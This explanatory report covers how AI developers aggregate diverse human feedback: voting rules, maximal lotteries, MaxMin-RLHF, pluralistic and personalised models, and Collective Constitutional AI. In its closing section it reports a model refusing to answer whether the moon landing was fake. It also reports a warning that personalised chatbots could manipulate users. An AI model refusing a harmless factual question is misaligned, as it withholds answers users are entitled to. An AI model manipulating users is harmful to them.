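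Forced comparisons can also make people look more opposed than they are. For *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three responses and three judges for each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. A system that keeps one winner would discard at least one other response that a majority accepted. For example, a question about Malaysia's independence could have the answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

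The 79 per cent figure is less striking than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The study also didn't train a reward model, which could score several responses highly. Still, it's a useful reminder that outvoted annotators may lose very little if they would have been happy with either response, though the student who needs a grant might be harmed.

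### Averaging values instead of votes

The plan for self-driving cars that Feffer and colleagues studied takes some account of the minority because it averages people's values. Each person has a preference vector, a list of weights for features of a crash such as the number of pedestrians, and the car follows the average vector. This method differs from RLHF, which fits scores to pooled comparisons, but it shows how a method that includes everyone can still treat a minority unfairly.

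In the simplest case there are two groups, and everyone within a group agrees. If the minority's share of the population is $\alpha$ and the angle between the groups' arrows is $\theta$, the minority wins this share of their disputes:

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\alpha \sin\theta}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\theta}\right).$$

The arctangent is the angle by which the minority shifts the average away from the majority's arrow. A 30 per cent minority wins about 26 per cent of disputes when the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, but only 12.5 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart. The minority falls further below its proportional share as the groups disagree more.

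Those figures assume that everyone reports their preferences honestly. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues therefore find that the majority wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium, a pair of fixed reports that neither group could improve on by changing only its own. For a 30 per cent minority, such an equilibrium exists as long as the angle is below about 155 degrees. Above that, at least one group could always do better by changing its report.

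Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person would give the minority influence in proportion to its 30 per cent share, but would leave a life-or-death policy to chance.

### Whose majority it is

A voting rule counts only the people the developer asks. Suppose that university graduates are 30 per cent of the public but 70 per cent of annotators, and that 80 per cent of graduates and 30 per cent of everyone else prefer a certain response. That response wins the vote with 65 per cent of annotators, even though only 45 per cent of the public prefer it, so most of the population loses. Mill's remark about those who manage to pass for the majority fits this case better than Tocqueville's fear of the majority itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)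 makes the same distinction when it says that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't capture society's preferences.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found early signs of this problem in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which put questions from US opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Models tuned on human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people than untuned models were. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, expressed more than 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden, which looks like one group's dominant view with its dissenters removed. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, Mormons and widowed people.

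More recent evidence points to different groups. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to similar survey questions. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across models. Yang studied reward models and Santurkar and colleagues studied chatbots, so the results don't directly conflict, but they make it hard to name one group whose views AI training always favours. Neither study shows that the annotators caused the pattern, since models also pick up opinions from the text they are trained on before anyone rates their responses.

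Recruiting more widely would only partly solve the problem. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues gathered feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. With a perfectly representative sample, the annotators' majority would match the public's, so a group that the public outvotes would still lose. In the Pell Grant example, the poorer students would lose even if the developer surveyed every user.

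The choice of which responses to offer can also exclude people before anyone votes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses written to reflect different values, such as secular or traditional ones. Their choices varied widely within every country, with the average close to the middle. But nearly all of the 21 leading models tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression when writing in English. The models' responses matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences, which makes their shared outlook a minority position on this measure.

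This makes it hard for annotators to correct the models. Some people who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, but they can't choose one if every candidate is secular. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets, on average, included one with traditional values. Asking the model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. They also used prompts from PRISM to test four ways of adapting a model to particular values. All four methods performed poorly with PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, but did substantially better with the more varied responses from a single model.

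## Other ways to combine feedback: new voting rules, several answers, personal models and public input

Developers who use RLHF usually end up with the Borda or Copeland rule without having chosen it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose an aggregation rule openly, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer and more widely accepted, and they think a varied group of people is less likely to miss something important.

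### Choosing the rule openly

The choice matters because sensible rules can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda rule picks C. Instant run-off, which keeps eliminating the option with the fewest first-place votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which follows head-to-head majorities but drops the narrowest majority if they form a cycle, picks B.

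In the simplest version of the proposal, several people rank the same responses to each prompt. The developer combines their rankings with a stated rule, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. In a more elaborate version, a model predicts how people with given characteristics would rate each response, and the developer combines the predictions for a sample that represents everyone the system affects. This resembles jury learning, but uses a representative sample instead of a jury that the operator picks.

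Social choice theory can't settle which rule to use. In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, compare two options using only how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result. Conitzer and colleagues criticize the Borda rule because near-duplicate responses can change its result, but they don't recommend a replacement. A developer who could guess how people would vote might also pick the rule that gives the result it wants, and with the 23 voters above it could get any result this way.

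### Randomising between responses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* does recommend a replacement. A maximal lottery gives each response $y$ a probability $p(y)$, chosen so that no rival response would beat the lottery on average:

$$\sum_{y} p(y)\,\big[P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } y'.$$

The term in brackets is the margin by which annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. Among the 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. The maximal lottery picks B about 64 per cent of the time, A 27 per cent and C 9 per cent. A developer can train a chatbot this way with Nash learning from human feedback, in which the chatbot competes against versions of itself and earns a reward when annotators would probably prefer its response.

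The lottery randomises only when majority preferences form a cycle. If one response beats every other head to head, even by 51 to 49, it gets all the probability. A minority then loses the compromise that the Borda rule sometimes selects. *Jackpot!* treats this as a merit, but anyone worried about minorities will consider it worse than the Borda rule in this respect.

A better argument for the lottery comes from a proof that Halpern and colleagues describe. If a developer knows only what percentage of annotators prefer one response to the other in each pair, no other rule has a meaningfully smaller worst-case loss of average welfare. A developer who wants to do better for a minority therefore needs more information, such as which annotator made each comparison.

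### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use exactly that information. They first prove that one reward model can't suit groups that differ. A group's alignment gap is the difference between the score it would give a chatbot tuned to that group alone and the score it gives the shared chatbot. With the constants gathered into $c$, the theorem is

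$$\text{gap}_u \ge c\,\frac{\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $\beta$ is again the weight of the drift penalty. Other things being equal, the guaranteed gap is nine times as large for a 10 per cent minority as for a 90 per cent majority.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but any single chatbot will leave a gap for at least one of two groups that want opposite things. The chatbot their own method produces also leaves a gap, though the method changes which group it affects.

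It starts with several reward models. The developer assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The developer then tunes one chatbot, checking at each step which group's average score is lowest and adjusting the chatbot to raise it. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

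where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$.

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority (80 per cent) wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. The test was easy because a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

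A larger test used the model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, this fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the tuned chatbot over the original, averaged over three pairs of groups.

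| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 55% | 53% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the first row. In that comparison, the second group gains about 4 points instead of 12. Each test used only 50 prompts.

The objective also doesn't depend on group size, which could give small groups too much power. Suppose one policy scores 9 with 99 per cent of people and 2 with the other 1 per cent, while another scores 3 with everyone. MaxMin-RLHF selects the second policy, so 99 per cent of people lose six points so that the rest can gain one. Comparisons between groups are also unreliable, because the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores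 changes none of its predicted choices but could change which group counts as worst off.

In practice, MaxMin-RLHF may help small groups too little. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes and found that the method served the minority worse as the minority shrank. The minority had to make up about 20 per cent of the data before it came close to parity, because a small group provides too few comparisons to train its own reward model well. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use the whole dataset to learn features that all the groups share, and use each group's comparisons only to learn how much weight it gives each feature. This improved win rates by up to 20 per cent.

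A developer can also choose a goal between helping the average person and helping the worst-off. Multiplying everyone's scores together, for instance, favours even outcomes but would still choose the first policy in the example above. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use an adjustable setting of this kind to decide whose preferences to ask about when human labels are scarce and AI models guess the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions, a strong enough focus on the worst-represented people cancels any extra weight the developer gives to a particular group. In tests with synthetic preferences and a milder setting, using true labels for 20 per cent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the accuracy gap between training on AI guesses and training on true labels.

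### Giving more than one answer

All these rules still produce one policy for everyone. Pluralistic alignment aims to reflect a range of views instead. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this.

An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. If a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, the model lays out the main positions. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective the user requests, such as a Buddhist's or a farmer's. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 30 per cent of that population think eating meat is wrong, 30 per cent of the model's replies will say that it is.

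Each has its own difficulty. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. A broad definition makes weak views look as credible as strong ones, while a strict one excludes small minorities. Steering can reduce a group to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism resembles the proportional representation that Mill favoured, but members of a parliament sit together, while a user who asks once sees only one answer. This approach would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

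Halpern and colleagues describe training a small set of reward models so that the share of models that score one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer that response. The developer can then show users several responses, merge them into one or choose among them at random.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether current training narrows the range of answers. They gave survey questions and a personality questionnaire to several models before and after tuning, and measured the distance between the models' answers and people's, where 0 means identical. On questions with US answers, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger Llama 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. It rose in every comparison except GPT-3's on the personality questionnaire. The tuned models' answers were also concentrated on fewer options.

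Aggregation can't be the whole explanation. Alpaca, one of the tuned models, learned by imitating sample answers, without a reward model. It also moved away from the human answers, though only slightly on the US questions. The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues found a narrow range of values in 21 newer models, but it didn't compare them with their untuned versions, so it can't show that tuning caused the narrow range.

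Some critics accept the case for pluralism but want firmer limits. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would allow Overton and steerable pluralism only above a non-negotiable floor of objective standards. It acknowledges that this floor would rule out a vast array of preferences people actually hold. Whoever sets the floor would therefore have considerable power over both minorities and majorities.

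### Learning each user's preferences

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about AI could sometimes split up, as friends can when they don't agree on a restaurant. Personalisation takes this to its limit by giving each user their own reward model.

No user makes enough comparisons to train one from scratch. Developers therefore learn a few components from everybody's data, such as brevity and warmth, and estimate only how much each user cares about them:

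$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{ik}\, \phi_k(x,y),$$

where $\phi_k$ is a shared component and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that user $i$ gives it. Suppose one response is two points better on brevity and another is two points better on warmth. A user with weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth prefers the brief one by 1.2 points, and so picks it about 77 per cent of the time. A user with the opposite weights picks it 23 per cent of the time. If these are the only two kinds of user and they are equally common, three choices of the brief response in similar comparisons make it about 37 times as likely that the user is the first kind.

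Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that current training serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60 per cent of people like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, personalisation can give each group the answers it prefers. Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15 to 30 per cent on a benchmark called LaMP. This is encouraging, but LaMP mostly tests whether a model can predict a person's choices or imitate their writing, for example by drafting a headline in a journalist's style, so the result is little evidence of how well personalisation serves people whose values are in the minority.

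The main worry about personal models is that a chatbot that learns what users like will keep confirming what they already think. Gârbacea warns that such a system could trap people in their current values, or use information about them to manipulate them. But shared models can also make the opinions people express more alike. Gârbacea cites research that found extensive use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

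Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, format and level of detail can vary freely, but factual accuracy and protection from harm must be the same for everyone. For value-laden topics, which fall in between, the system should let users see and correct what it has inferred about them, and should expose them to other views. The boundary depends on whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or others, much like the one Mill drew around individual liberty. It is least precise for value-laden topics, where people most often disagree about what harms others.

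Personalisation also can't help when one decision applies to everyone. For example, a platform either removes a comment or leaves it up. Conitzer and colleagues note that a national government may want a single system for all its citizens.

### Asking the public for principles

For shared decisions, a developer can ask the public directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write the principles for a chatbot. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the two organisations used Constitutional AI because people can read and debate written principles more easily than they can inspect other training methods.

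The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, 275 remained.

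Polis then sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The researchers ranked each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, the product of the rates of agreement in each group $g$:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

This is a bridging method, which favours statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. If one group contains 80 per cent of participants, a statement supported by everyone in that group and 40 per cent of the other has 88 per cent support overall but scores only 0.40. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74. Huang and colleagues chose the formula partly to protect against the tyranny of the majority. Sorensen and colleagues mention that Twitter's Community Notes also uses bridging, relying on agreement between users who often disagree to moderate misinformation.

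The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. About half the concepts matched Anthropic's, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one of which came from the public. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two scored almost equally on language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public's model matched the opinions of every US political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points,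 probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

Bridging gives an opinion group something close to a veto, but only if the group is distinct enough for the software to find. Within either of the two groups, a majority could still outvote dissenters. Bridging also doesn't guarantee a minority any principles of its own. Under a proportional rule like the one Mill supported, a group with 10 per cent of the votes could claim nine of the 95 ideas. With group-aware consensus it might get none, because each of its ideas would also need wide support in the other group. The constitution tends not to cover questions on which the groups disagree, though a minority most needs protection on those.

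*Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues more broadly that projects claiming to be pluralistic or collective can fall short of democratic legitimacy, and that their theoretical foundations are fragile. Huang and colleagues openly acknowledge that they made many choices themselves, including whom to invite, which statements to remove and where to set the cut-off.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a small number of people still make many of the important choices in AI development. They propose testing public-input methods against formal criteria from voting theory and seeking collective input on every stage of development, starting with whether to build a system at all. They also want the public to decide how much weight each group's preferences should carry, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts.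 They don't test these proposals in practice. Newer tools might make such councils easier to run. Halpern and colleagues point to AI mediators such as the Habermas machine, which helps groups find positions they can share.
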